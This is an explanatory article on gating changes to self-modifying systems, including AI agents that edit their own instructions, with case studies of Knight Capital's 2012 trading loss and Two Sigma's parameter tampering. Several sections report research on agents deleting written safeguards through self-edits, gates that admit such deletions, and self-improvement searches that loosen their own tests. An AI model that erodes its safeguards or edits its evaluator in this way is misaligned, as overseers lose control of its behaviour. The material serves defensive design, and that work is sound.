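# Checks before, during and after an automated system changes itself: trading systems, machine-learning pipelines and AI agents

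## How a system can change itself, and where checks can be placed

A self-modifying system is an automated system whose own output changes its later behaviour. For example, a thermostat that learns when a household gets up uses what it records this week to decide when to turn on the heating next week. An AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop and can act through tools) also qualifies if it writes a rule for itself and follows the rule in later tasks. Keeping records is not enough. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions: the system must use feedback from its own runs to build or select the revision, and later runs must load the accepted revision. A person may still approve each revision. A system that engineers alter by hand, as at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, is not self-modifying in this strict sense, but the change takes the same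 path to live use and needs the same checks.

### Four levels of change

The shallowest level is a system's parameters, the named settings that its designer exposed, such as the thermostat's start time. (The term here excludes a model's weights, which AI researchers often also call parameters.) Anyone can read a setting and restore its old value.

The next level down is instructions and configuration, the text that a program reads as it runs. An AI personal assistant changes itself at this level when it adds "no meetings before ten" to its own standing notes. A line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, called a diff, shows exactly what changed, and restoring the previous file undoes the edit. The edit's effect is harder to predict, because a language model may apply a new sentence more broadly than its writer intended.

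A system can also change its code. An AI office assistant might write a small program that totals spreadsheets and save it to use again the next month. Diffs work on code too, and testers can run it before anything depends on it. But a code change can also alter the software that runs the rest of the system, including the routines for recovering from a bad change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) ranks changes to a coding agent by how deep in the system they are, from its tools and notes, through its control code, to the model itself.

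The deepest level is the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a neural network has learned. A phone keyboard that retrains its word predictions on its owner's messages changes its weights. The difference between two sets of weights is easy to compute but very hard to interpret, and Wei and colleagues note that explaining why two versions of a model behave differently can take further controlled experiments. An operator who kept the earlier copy can restore it, but then loses everything the model has learned since. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, concludes that lenders should let AI agents revise only their harness, the instructions and tool logic around a fixed model, because each such edit has a name, a cause and a test. He acknowledges that a system restricted this way cannot learn anything that instructions and ready-made components cannot express.

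### The path of one change

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has refused several valid refunds and, based on those failures, drafts a new line for its own instructions: "Approve refunds under $50 without a receipt." That line is a *candidate change*, a modification the agent has proposed but the shop has not yet adopted.

*Pre-action checks* come before the candidate takes effect on the live system. One is authorisation, which establishes whether the agent may change refund policy at all and who has to sign. In trading rules, a *material change* is one large enough to require new testing and approval. Testers then run the new version in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no route to real customers or real money. They can use *replay*, which means running the new version on recorded past conversations and comparing the results with the originals. The recordings need to include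 conversations that went well, because a repair in one place can cause a *regression*, a loss of performance on something the system did well before. A *protected case* is a past success that the candidate must not spoil. The shop's protected cases might include fraudulent claims that the agent turned down.

The results go to the *gate*, which accepts or rejects the candidate. Its *admission rule* is the exact condition that a candidate must meet to pass. Akhtyamov gives one for a lender's compliance screen that he simulated. If the candidate corrects *b* and spoils *c* of the *n* past cases where the error in question could occur, the 95% confidence interval for the net gain, (*b* − *c*)/*n*, must lie entirely above zero. The candidate may also spoil no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right. One candidate would have stopped the screen from flagging officially designated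 persons. It removed 287 false alarms and added 4, a clear gain, but the gate rejected it because it also spoiled 864 of the 6,696 cases (12.9%) that the current version got right.

*Procedural checks* apply while operators put an accepted change into effect. They are needed separately because, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out, a change can be correct in its final state and still unsafe while it is being applied. Halfway through the shop's update, for example, some servers follow the old refund rule and some the new. In a *staged release*, the new version goes live on a small share of servers, users or trades first. Engineers also call this canarying, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. A manager may have to approve each expansion, and a live limit of, say, $2,000 in refunds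 an hour caps the damage in the meantime. If the shop assigns customers at random to the old and new versions and compares the outcomes, it is running an *A/B test*. It will often have to judge the result by a *proxy metric*, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. For example, the shop wants loyal customers and little fraud, but by Friday it can count only thumbs-up ratings, which will be high even if the agent is giving away money.

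*Post-action checks* are meant to detect harm and undo it after the change is live. Staff monitor refunds and complaints, and they rerun the protected cases on the live version. *Rollback* returns the system to an earlier version. A *kill switch* stops its activity at once, for use when waiting for a diagnosis would do more harm than an outage. Wei and colleagues stress that rollback restores software but does not reverse its effects on the world, such as refunds already paid or an injury caused by a robot. Akhtyamov warns that even the restored software may respond differently to identical instructions if an outside company supplies the language model and has updated it in the meantime.

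Not every system follows this order. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) describes an assistant whose edits to its own instructions take effect immediately, and the gate then scores them over the next several sessions. In the same design, new tool code must first pass tests in a sandbox without network access. Names for the stages also differ. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, divides much the same process into prevention, activation control, monitoring, containment and recovery.

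### The two errors of a gate

A gate can accept a harmful change or reject a safe one. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) uses the standard measures: the false acceptance rate, which is the share of harmful changes that pass, and the true positive rate, which is the share of safe changes that pass. Most gates compare a score with a threshold. Because the scores of harmful and safe changes overlap, raising the threshold blocks more harmful changes but also more safe ones.

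*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured the trade-off between accepting useful edits and blocking harmful ones in agents that edit their own instructions. An edit was kept only if the agent's success on a batch of tasks improved by a statistically significant amount. At the usual 5% significance level, an edit that truly raised success by 7.5 percentage points passed in only 8% of decisions. At a 20% level, it passed in 54% of decisions, but 17% of edits that deleted a safeguard also passed.

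Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires evidence that better separates safe candidates from harmful ones. In synthetic data, Scrivens set the distance between the average safe and the average harmful candidate at half a standard deviation, and the best classifier accepted 42% of the harmful candidates and 55% of the safe ones. At two standard deviations, it accepted 19% of the harmful and 86% of the safe. A small neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles was a harder case, because safe and unsafe changes to it looked nearly alike. One gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another rejected almost all changes, accepting 2% of the unsafe and 1% of the safe.

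Small error rates also add up when a system keeps proposing changes. If a gate accepts 2% of harmful candidates and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 harmful candidates is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Scrivens restates a theorem about an endless series of changes, in which the distributions of harmful and beneficial candidates overlap. If the gate tightens fast enough that its rates of accepting harmful changes add up to a finite total, then under the theorem's conditions its rates of accepting beneficial changes do too, and improvement eventually stops. Scrivens proposes accepting only changes so small that a proof rules out harm. This worked on small networks, but for a language model with 7.6 billion weights, the guarantee relied on an estimated constant.

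A strict limit can also block good changes without making the system safer. In the hardest setting of Akhtyamov's simulation, the gate rejected the exact correct repair 24 times because random execution errors pushed it over the 0.5% tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, the gate never rejected it, and no harmful change got in at either value. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check for fewer visible errors in recent cases, 309 of the 550 changes that passed were harmful. Reviewers in the simulation looked at every customer the screen flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so a version that flagged fewer people appeared to make fewer mistakes. A random search proposed the changes in these runs, and a language model writing free text could produce stranger ones.

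### What several checks are worth together

Because no gate is error-free, operators layer several checks. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which safety researchers use to picture these layers, each barrier has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up (*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*). The risk depends as much on how often the checks miss the same problem as on how much each one misses.

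Suppose three checks miss 20%, 30% and 50% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, the shares multiply:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.03

Suppose three checks miss 20%, 30% and 50% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, 20 of every 100 harmful changes get past the first check, 6 of those get past the second, and 3 get past all three. But if the other two checks also miss the same 20 changes that the first one misses, all 20 get through, and the two weaker checks add nothing. No more than 20 can get through, because the first check stops the other 80. The individual miss rates are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to work out how many harmful changes will get through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion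 cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they fail on the same occasions.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where real checks fall between these extremes. The gates in the study checked single actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database, rather than changes to the agents themselves, but the same arithmetic applies. Yang used 560 actions that a gate ought to block, and counted referral to a human as a catch. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A list of fixed text patterns missed 13.4% alone but 1.3% when paired with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% predicted for independent errors. Extending the list cut its own misses by a fifth, but stacks of three judges plus the list caught no more harmful actions,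 because the judges already caught the ones the longer list added. These results support pairing different kinds of check over adding another judge of the same kind, although nobody in the study was trying to evade the gates, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write around them.

Layered safeguards have a further problem when the system can edit them. In an experiment by So and colleagues, an agent had four overlapping written safeguards against using another person's login details. While one safeguard still works, deleting another causes almost no visible harm, so a gate is unlikely to block the deletion. In one case the gate accepted three deletions in a row, and the agent still misused credentials in only 2.5% of runs. With a weaker language model, the same instructions led to misuse in 57.5% of runs. More testing did not reliably help. In a second environment, where one safeguard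 reduced the agent's task success slightly, all six agents stayed protected when the gate used 20 tasks per batch, but all six lost protection when it used 40, because the larger batch was better at detecting the gain from removing the safeguard.

### Keeping the gate out of reach

A gate therefore works only if the system being changed cannot edit the gate, its test data or its records. Otherwise, the system could lower the gate's threshold, drop the test cases it fails, or alter the records so that operators cannot tell which change to undo. This doesn't require bad intent, because a search for higher scores will end up loosening the test if it can.

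In practice this means separating the part of the system that proposes a change from the gate that approves it. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let an agent write any rules for itself, but keep the evaluator, the gate, the replay cases and the record of accepted rules beyond the reach of its tools. Wei and colleagues similarly let an agent revise its internal critics but not the final assessment. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) calls for writing the acceptance test before the feature it protects, so that the system is tested against a target it did not choose. A persuasive candidate might sway a reviewer that is itself a language model, so the design in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) runs four fixed mechanical checks first, and the reviewer cannot overrule a rejection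 by these checks. Akhtyamov's gate logs each decision before deployment and cryptographically links each entry to the previous one, so deleting or reordering entries leaves a detectable break.

In four runs, So and colleagues tried the same separation on safeguards, restoring the safety text after every edit. All four agents kept their safeguards, and misuse under the weaker model was 1.9%. However, one agent still acquired a tip against "extra profile/account checks" in a part of its instructions that remained editable, so locking the safety text left its behaviour open to change. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent is not trying to get around their gate, and they say the gate cannot catch a harm that none of its measurements detect.

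## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading update that no check stopped

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its staff installed new software on only seven of eight servers. Although people made the entire change, the case comes first because the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), documented a missing or ineffective check at each stage. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

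### The router and the leftover code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its main systems was SMARS, an order router that decided where to send orders and sent them at high speed. The router received *parent orders*, such as a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares, and split them into *child orders* for exchanges and other trading venues. It might send 300 shares to one venue and 700 to another, depending on what each had on offer. Once those trades had gone through, it had to register that the parent order was complete and stop sending child orders.

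An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded for each parent order, and stopped when the total reached the size of the order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order with the right marking could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight didn't retest Power Peg afterwards, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop when an order was complete.

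In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could join the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker attached to an order. An order flagged "yes" started the new function on a server with the new code, but started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

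### From installation to the end of trading

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to the eighth server. Installing the code in stages could have caught a fault in the new function only if the first few servers had used that function for live orders before the rest. But the exchange's scheme began on 1 August, and all eight servers started handling the new orders that morning.

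The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when some of the new orders reached the router for pre-market trading and an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

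When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession without checking how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. (The SEC (2013) press release on the settlement gives 4 million as the number of orders sent, but the settlement order gives it as the number of completed trades.) By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. The trading also affected other investors, because in 37 of the stocks Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume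 and the price moved by more than 10%.

### Before the change: checks that could have prevented the loss

Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation and had no written procedure for deploying code to this router, although other groups in the firm had them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server and prevented the incident. To find it, the second person would have needed to compare the software on all eight servers with the version Knight meant to install. A reviewer who read the new code, or a tester who ran it in a sandbox, would have found nothing wrong, because the code worked on the seven servers that had it.

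A retest in 2005 could also have prevented the loss by showing that Power Peg no longer stopped, if Knight had then repaired or deleted it. With a working counter, the eighth server would still have used the wrong function in 2012, but it would have stopped when each order was complete. Knight could also have avoided the conflict by giving the new function its own flag, because that flag would not have started Power Peg in the old code.

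The emails were the last chance to act before any harm. The SEC considers that Knight could have prevented the loss by including them in its monitoring. Staff would have had about an hour and a half to trace the error or, if they couldn't, to keep the router disconnected when the market opened. Monitoring the emails is a less certain safeguard than the double-check, because someone would have had to understand an unfamiliar message in time.

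### During trading: limits that Knight lacked or had not connected

A *pre-trade limit* is an automatic check on each order before it leaves for the market. Some limits apply to a single order, such as a maximum size or a maximum distance from the current price. Others apply to the firm's total exposure. A simple version of a total limit accepts a new order only if

*E* + *O* + *v* ≤ *L*

where *E* is the value of the positions the firm already holds, *O* is the value of orders it has sent but which have not yet traded, *v* is the value of the new order and *L* is the limit. Suppose the limit is $2 million, and a firm holds $1.5 million in positions and has $0.4 million in outstanding orders. The check rejects a new order for $0.2 million, because the total would be $2.1 million. If the check left out the outstanding orders, it would count only $1.7 million and let the order through. Knight's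 position limits, which covered only some of its trading groups, had this gap.

Pre-trade limits are useful after a software change because they work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. But they must come after the fault in an order's path. Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that matched customers' orders inside the firm. All three came before the router, which created the bad orders itself, so none of these checks caught them.

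The most direct control Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, such a control could block any child order that would take the total above 1,000. It would not have prevented the fault on the eighth server, but checking each child order before it left would have limited the loss to almost nothing. A comparison every few minutes would have let through far more excess orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when its output became abnormal.

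The router had one price limit, which stopped orders from trading more than 9.5% away from the best quoted price at the time the parent order arrived. The limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for use in the opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders. Even if it had applied, it would have stopped only trades at extreme prices, and each surplus order could look normal on its own.

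Knight also had a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, where the unwanted shares accumulated. This account temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold short together, so at the average pace the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. If an automatic stop had triggered at that point, and Knight had lost the same proportion as it did on the full amount, about 7%, the loss would have been around $140,000. Child orders already on their way to exchanges could still have traded, which would have made the loss somewhat higher.

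### After the change: a monitoring screen and an unsafe rollback

Knight monitored its risk mainly with PMON, a screen that showed positions after trades had taken place. At the market opening, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. But PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limit, so viewers had to know the limit already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. Because the 33 Account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from.

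A better screen could have limited the loss but not prevented it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so even a team that stopped the router within five minutes might have lost around $50 million.

Knight had no written procedure for an incident like this and left its technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, staff rolled back the update by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the "yes" flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers, so the rollback spread the fault from one server to the other seven.

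Restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version can correctly handle what the rest of the system now sends it. Knight's old code had been harmless before 1 August because no live order triggered it. By the time staff restored it, customers were sending orders for the new scheme, and these carried the flag whose meaning Knight had changed. To restore the old code safely, staff would also have had to stop sending orders with that flag. The same danger arises when a new version has rewritten stored records in a format that the old version misreads. Operators can look for such problems beforehand by running the old version in a sandbox on both current and past inputs.

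A kill switch that disconnected the router would have left some customers' orders unfilled for a time, but it would have stopped the unwanted positions from growing. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The sooner staff acted on such guidance, the smaller the loss would have been.

### What the market access rule requires

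The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule dates from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) and covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Its full text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), has four main requirements for these brokers:

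- Under paragraph (b), a broker must maintain and document controls "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of its market access.
- Paragraph (c) requires automatic limits. The broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance. It must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Other controls must enforce legal requirements, such as bans on particular people trading particular shares.
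- Paragraph (d) keeps these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", although it may assign some of the legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker.
- Paragraph (e) requires a review of the controls at least once a year, and an annual certificate from the chief executive that they comply.

Knight broke paragraph (c) because it had no firm-wide capital threshold that could stop orders and no adequate check for erroneous orders as they left the router. The SEC found several breaches of paragraph (b), including a lack of controls on installing code and on unused code, a lack of guidance for incidents, and an incomplete written description of the firm's controls.

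The breaches of paragraph (e) help to explain why the gaps lasted. Knight's compliance staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An accident in October 2011 had given the firm a reason to ask. After a weekend test of Knight's disaster recovery, a trading desk went on using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. A wider review could have prevented the 2012 loss only by leading Knight to add one of the missing controls. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, but correcting that wording alone would not have prevented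 the loss.

In the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. European rules expressly require firms to test trading algorithms and have a kill switch, but the text of Rule 15c3-5 does not mention software updates. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* therefore drew brokers' attention to how broadly the SEC had read the rule. In its order, the SEC treated orderly deployment, retesting unused code and review by a second technician as part of managing the risks of market access. That reading gives brokers a reason to check changes in advance, but the rule's specific numerical controls apply to orders after the changed software has produced them.

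### The rule in 2026

The market access rule remains in force, and a change the SEC proposed in June 2026 would not alter these duties. The SEC wants to abolish Rule 611, which restricts trades at prices worse than the best displayed. Paragraph (b) of the market access rule exempts brokers from most of its requirements when they route orders for an exchange to comply with Rule 611, and the proposal would delete the part of the exemption that refers to that rule. *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), lists this among the conforming amendments, which keep other rules consistent with the main change. The proposal was still pending in October, when *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reported that a senior SEC official expected Rule 611 to end in the first quarter of 2027.

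Some brokers still fall short of the rule in ways that resemble Knight's failures. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, lists recent examples in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some firms excluded certain types of order from their price controls. Others relied on several separate control systems without considering their combined exposure, or used an outside company's controls without understanding how they worked.

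FINRA recommends that firms test whether their *hard blocks*, which reject an order outright, trigger when they should. For *soft blocks*, which hold an order until an employee decides whether to release it, FINRA recommends that employees record their reasons for releasing an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

The limits can also change during the day. A trader who reaches a credit limit may ask for a temporary increase, and FINRA found firms that did not require approval for such changes, did not record the reasons, or did not make sure the limit returned to its old value. An order can then pass every automatic check because someone has raised the limit.

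## Two Sigma, 2019–2023: model parameters that could be changed without approval

At Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm whose computer models decide what to buy and sell, a researcher changed how models behaved without touching their code. Between November 2021 and August 2023, according to the SEC, he altered parameters in 14 models that were already trading clients' money. Some funds and accounts ended up more than $400 million better off than they would otherwise have been, and others about $165 million worse off. A person made each change, so the models were not self-modifying, but the changes bypassed the firm's checks on its code.

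Most of the public facts come from a settlement the SEC (2025) announced in January 2025. Two affiliated companies, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings. The researcher was not a party to it and denies responsibility for the losses.

### Code in one store, parameters in another

A forecasting model at Two Sigma consisted of code, which set out the steps of the calculation, and parameters, which were the numbers the code loaded when it ran. A machine-learning model may load a very large set of these numbers. The code sat in a protected file, the "Jar", which only the firm's engineers could update. As the models came to need more parameters, researchers put the larger sets in a database called celFS, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. Researchers and various other staff could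 both read and write to celFS.

Because only the code was guarded, people could still change how the models behaved. Suppose a model's code forecasts a share's price change over the next week by multiplying its change over the past week by a parameter *w*. If *w* is −0.1, a share that has just risen 5% gets a forecast of −0.5%, and the fund sells. If someone then changes *w* to +0.1 in the database, the forecast becomes +0.5% and the fund buys. Every trade the model suggests is reversed, but the code is identical to the version the engineers checked, so a diff shows nothing and any test of the code still passes. Code checks would also miss the change when an AI agent retrains its own model, since retraining can change the weights without changing the code.

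### What a decorrelation parameter does

The researcher changed *decorrelation parameters*, which set how much of a model's overlap with other models to remove from its forecast before the fund uses it. Two models may respond to the same pattern in the market. If the fund adds up their forecasts, it counts the same evidence twice and buys too much. The SEC described removing the overlap as important to Two Sigma because such redundancy could lead the firm to trade more or less of a security than it intended.

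A simplified, invented version has two models, A and B. Model B's adjusted forecast is

*g* = *r* − *λf*

where *r* is B's raw forecast, *f* is A's forecast and *λ* is the decorrelation parameter. Suppose A forecasts that a share will rise 2%, and B's raw forecast is 3%, partly because it has picked up the same pattern as A. With *λ* at 1, B contributes only the 1% that A has not already supplied. The two forecasts add up to 3%. If the fund invests $1 million for each percentage point, it buys $3 million of the share.

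Setting *λ* to zero switches the subtraction off. B now contributes its full 3%, the total rises to 5%, and the fund buys $5 million of the share, although nobody has learned anything new about it. If the share then rises or falls 3%, the fund gains or loses $150,000 instead of $90,000. To pay for the extra $2 million of this share, the fund may also hold less of other shares than it should.

The change also makes B look better than it is. Suppose the firm divides the profit between the models in proportion to their forecasts. After the 3% rise, A's credit is $60,000 with or without the change, but B's goes from $30,000 to $90,000. The credit is a proxy metric for what B adds to the fund, and the change to *λ* tripled it without improving B's forecasts.

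The SEC made a similar allegation when it sued the researcher, Jian Wu, in September 2025. Its summary of the complaint, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleges that Wu presented his models' forecasts as unique when his changes had made them effectively replicate those of other Two Sigma models. The complaint, as quoted in Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*, adds that this led the firm to overestimate how much "alpha" (return beyond that of the market as a whole) his models produced that its other models had missed. Wu's pay for 2022 was about $23 million. It had been $2.8 million in 2021, according to his own account in a court filing described in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

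### Full approval, light approval and the line between them

Two Sigma had to approve a new model before releasing it into live trading. Small changes to a released model went through a lighter process, and until mid-2022 anyone who could write to celFS could skip even that. The distinction between a new model and a small change became part of the dispute. In the Bloomberg column *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator*, Levine (2023) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a person close to the matter said that Wu had adjusted how the models were calibrated but had not altered the models themselves. In the same report, Aaron Brown, a veteran of quantitative trading with no knowledge of the case, said that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

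Brown's view is safer, though a firm does need a lighter process for routine recalibrations. If each one required the full approval for a new model, researchers would either stop making useful updates or find a way round the procedure. But "calibration" describes the kind of edit, which is a poor guide to its effect. In the decorrelation example, changing one number made the position two thirds larger.

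A better threshold depends on what the change does to trading. The firm could replay the old and new versions on the past year's data and require full approval if, say, any position differed by more than 5%. The replay has to include the firm's other models, because B's forecasts could look sensible in isolation. It should also compare the candidate with the last version that went through full approval, not just with yesterday's. Otherwise ten successive changes of 4% would each avoid full approval and together enlarge a position by 48%. European and British trading rules set the threshold at a "material change".

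### Four years of warnings

Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019 and told senior management about it. Several people and groups, including one of the firm's co-founders, proposed solutions, but they could not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this" and that work was under way to limit write access to data engineers. By then, according to the SEC, the unauthorised changes had been going on for about two months.

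The disagreement may have stemmed from a conflict between the firm's founders. Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars* reports that John Overdeck led the researchers who designed the models, while David Siegel led the engineers who built the systems that ran them. Restricting celFS to engineers would therefore have moved control over live models from Overdeck's staff to Siegel's. In March 2023 the firm warned in a regulatory filing that the founders' conflict was affecting employees' ability to carry out important research and engineering projects. In his court filing, Wu blamed the feud for the weak controls. He had an obvious interest in doing so, and the SEC's announcement of the settlement does not mention the feud, but the explanation is plausible.

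The firm finally acted after an employee overwrote the parameters of several models by mistake. Staff rolled back the changes before the market opened, but this depended on somebody noticing the error within hours. A deliberate change that leaves a model running normally is much harder to notice.

From June 2022, Two Sigma let only certain engineers change parameters in celFS. Anyone else had to submit a written request, or *ticket*. This made another accidental overwrite less likely and left a record of who had requested each change. But the engineers made the requested changes without a substantive review, and the SEC found that the researcher knew they would. He had made some of his earlier changes undetected, and he now submitted tickets as required.

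A procedure that carries out every request accepts all safe changes and all unsafe ones, so its true positive rate and false acceptance rate are both 100%. It may even be worse than having no procedure if managers see completed tickets and assume that someone has judged the changes. An engineer who knows how to write a value into a database may be unable to tell how that value will affect a portfolio.

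### Discovery and outcome

Two Sigma began to monitor celFS in August 2023 and identified the changes, some of which had by then been live for up to 21 months. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Levine quotes, executives had already become aware of the changes that summer because some of the firm's models were more closely correlated than expected. The two accounts are consistent, because switching off decorrelation should produce unexpected correlation, and the database was the place to look for the cause.

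The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that, after the discovery, Wu made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. If that is right, a person under suspicion could still alter the main evidence against him, unless the firm held earlier copies that he could not reach.

The firm reported the matter to the SEC in 2023 and repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out. Early press reports put the gains at $450 million and the losses at $170 million. Under the settlement, each of the two companies paid a $45 million penalty. The SEC found that they had failed to deal with a known weakness, had no adequate written policies for it and had not properly supervised the researcher. The combined $90 million also covered an unrelated breach of whistleblower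 rules. Two Sigma said that it had since improved its policies, procedures and oversight.

In his defence, Wu said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval and that no policy covered what he did. This is partly consistent with the SEC's findings about the firm. The lack of a policy would weaken the charge that he broke a rule, but it would not answer the allegation that he misled the firm about what his models were forecasting. As of September 2025, prosecutors described him as a fugitive and no court had ruled on the charges.

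### Why total profit was a poor alarm

Monitoring the firm's total profit might not have revealed the changes. Most loss alarms are triggered by a fall, but the $400 million of overperformance outweighed the $165 million of underperformance, leaving the total about $235 million higher than it would have been without the changes.

Watching each fund separately would have helped less than it seems, because "underperformance" here means doing worse than with the intended parameters. A fund could make money all year and still underperform. To find the shortfall, an analyst would have to replay the year with the approved parameters and compare the results, and would first need a reason to suspect that the live parameters were different. Levine adds that for a firm that aims for high returns relative to risk, or for returns that do not move together, an unexpectedly high profit can be an early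 sign of trouble. In the example with models A and B, the larger profit and the larger loss came from the same oversized position.

Order limits, which would have saved Knight Capital most of its money, were no better suited to this problem, because each order from an altered model could be of ordinary size and at an ordinary price. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that rules of this kind constrain what a trading system may do but do not test whether its decision policy has drifted from the one the firm validated. It also notes that conventional model validation assumes a model will stay stable between periodic reviews. At Two Sigma, anyone who could write to celFS could alter a model the day after a review.

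Correlation between models was more informative than profit, but a firm that calculates it from daily returns can be slow to detect a change. With 60 trading days of data, the measured correlation between two unrelated models has a standard error of about 0.13, so a rise of 0.1 could easily be chance. A firm would usually detect a new overlap sooner by comparing the models' forecasts across thousands of shares.

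### Matching every change to an approval

An automatic check that every parameter change matched an approval would have been a sufficient control. When the firm approves a model, it can store a *hash* of the code and parameters together, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number. Before trading starts each morning, a program can calculate the hash of the live version and compare it with the approved one. If they differ, the model runs on its last approved parameters until someone explains the difference.

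Nobody running this check, known in finance as a reconciliation, has to judge whether a change is profitable or understand what a parameter means. If the database log shows 12 changes in a week and the register holds 11 approvals, somebody has to explain the extra change. The check detects accidental and fraudulent changes equally well. Run daily, it would have exposed the first unauthorised change in November 2021 within a day. If Wu is right that his colleagues routinely did the same, it would have exposed their changes too, and the firm would have had to decide in 2021 which of them it allowed.

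If the firm had matched changes against its tickets from June 2022 onwards, the researcher's requests would have passed, because each had a ticket. An approval therefore has to name the exact new values and come from a second person who has seen a replay of how those values affect the whole portfolio. The people whose changes are recorded must not be able to alter the register or the log.

Prosecutors allege that Wu also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, which could mislead even a careful approver. A reconciliation of the live model against the approved one would not reveal the problem, because the two would match. To prevent this, the approver has to choose the test data and run the test independently.

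## European and British rules for changing a trading algorithm

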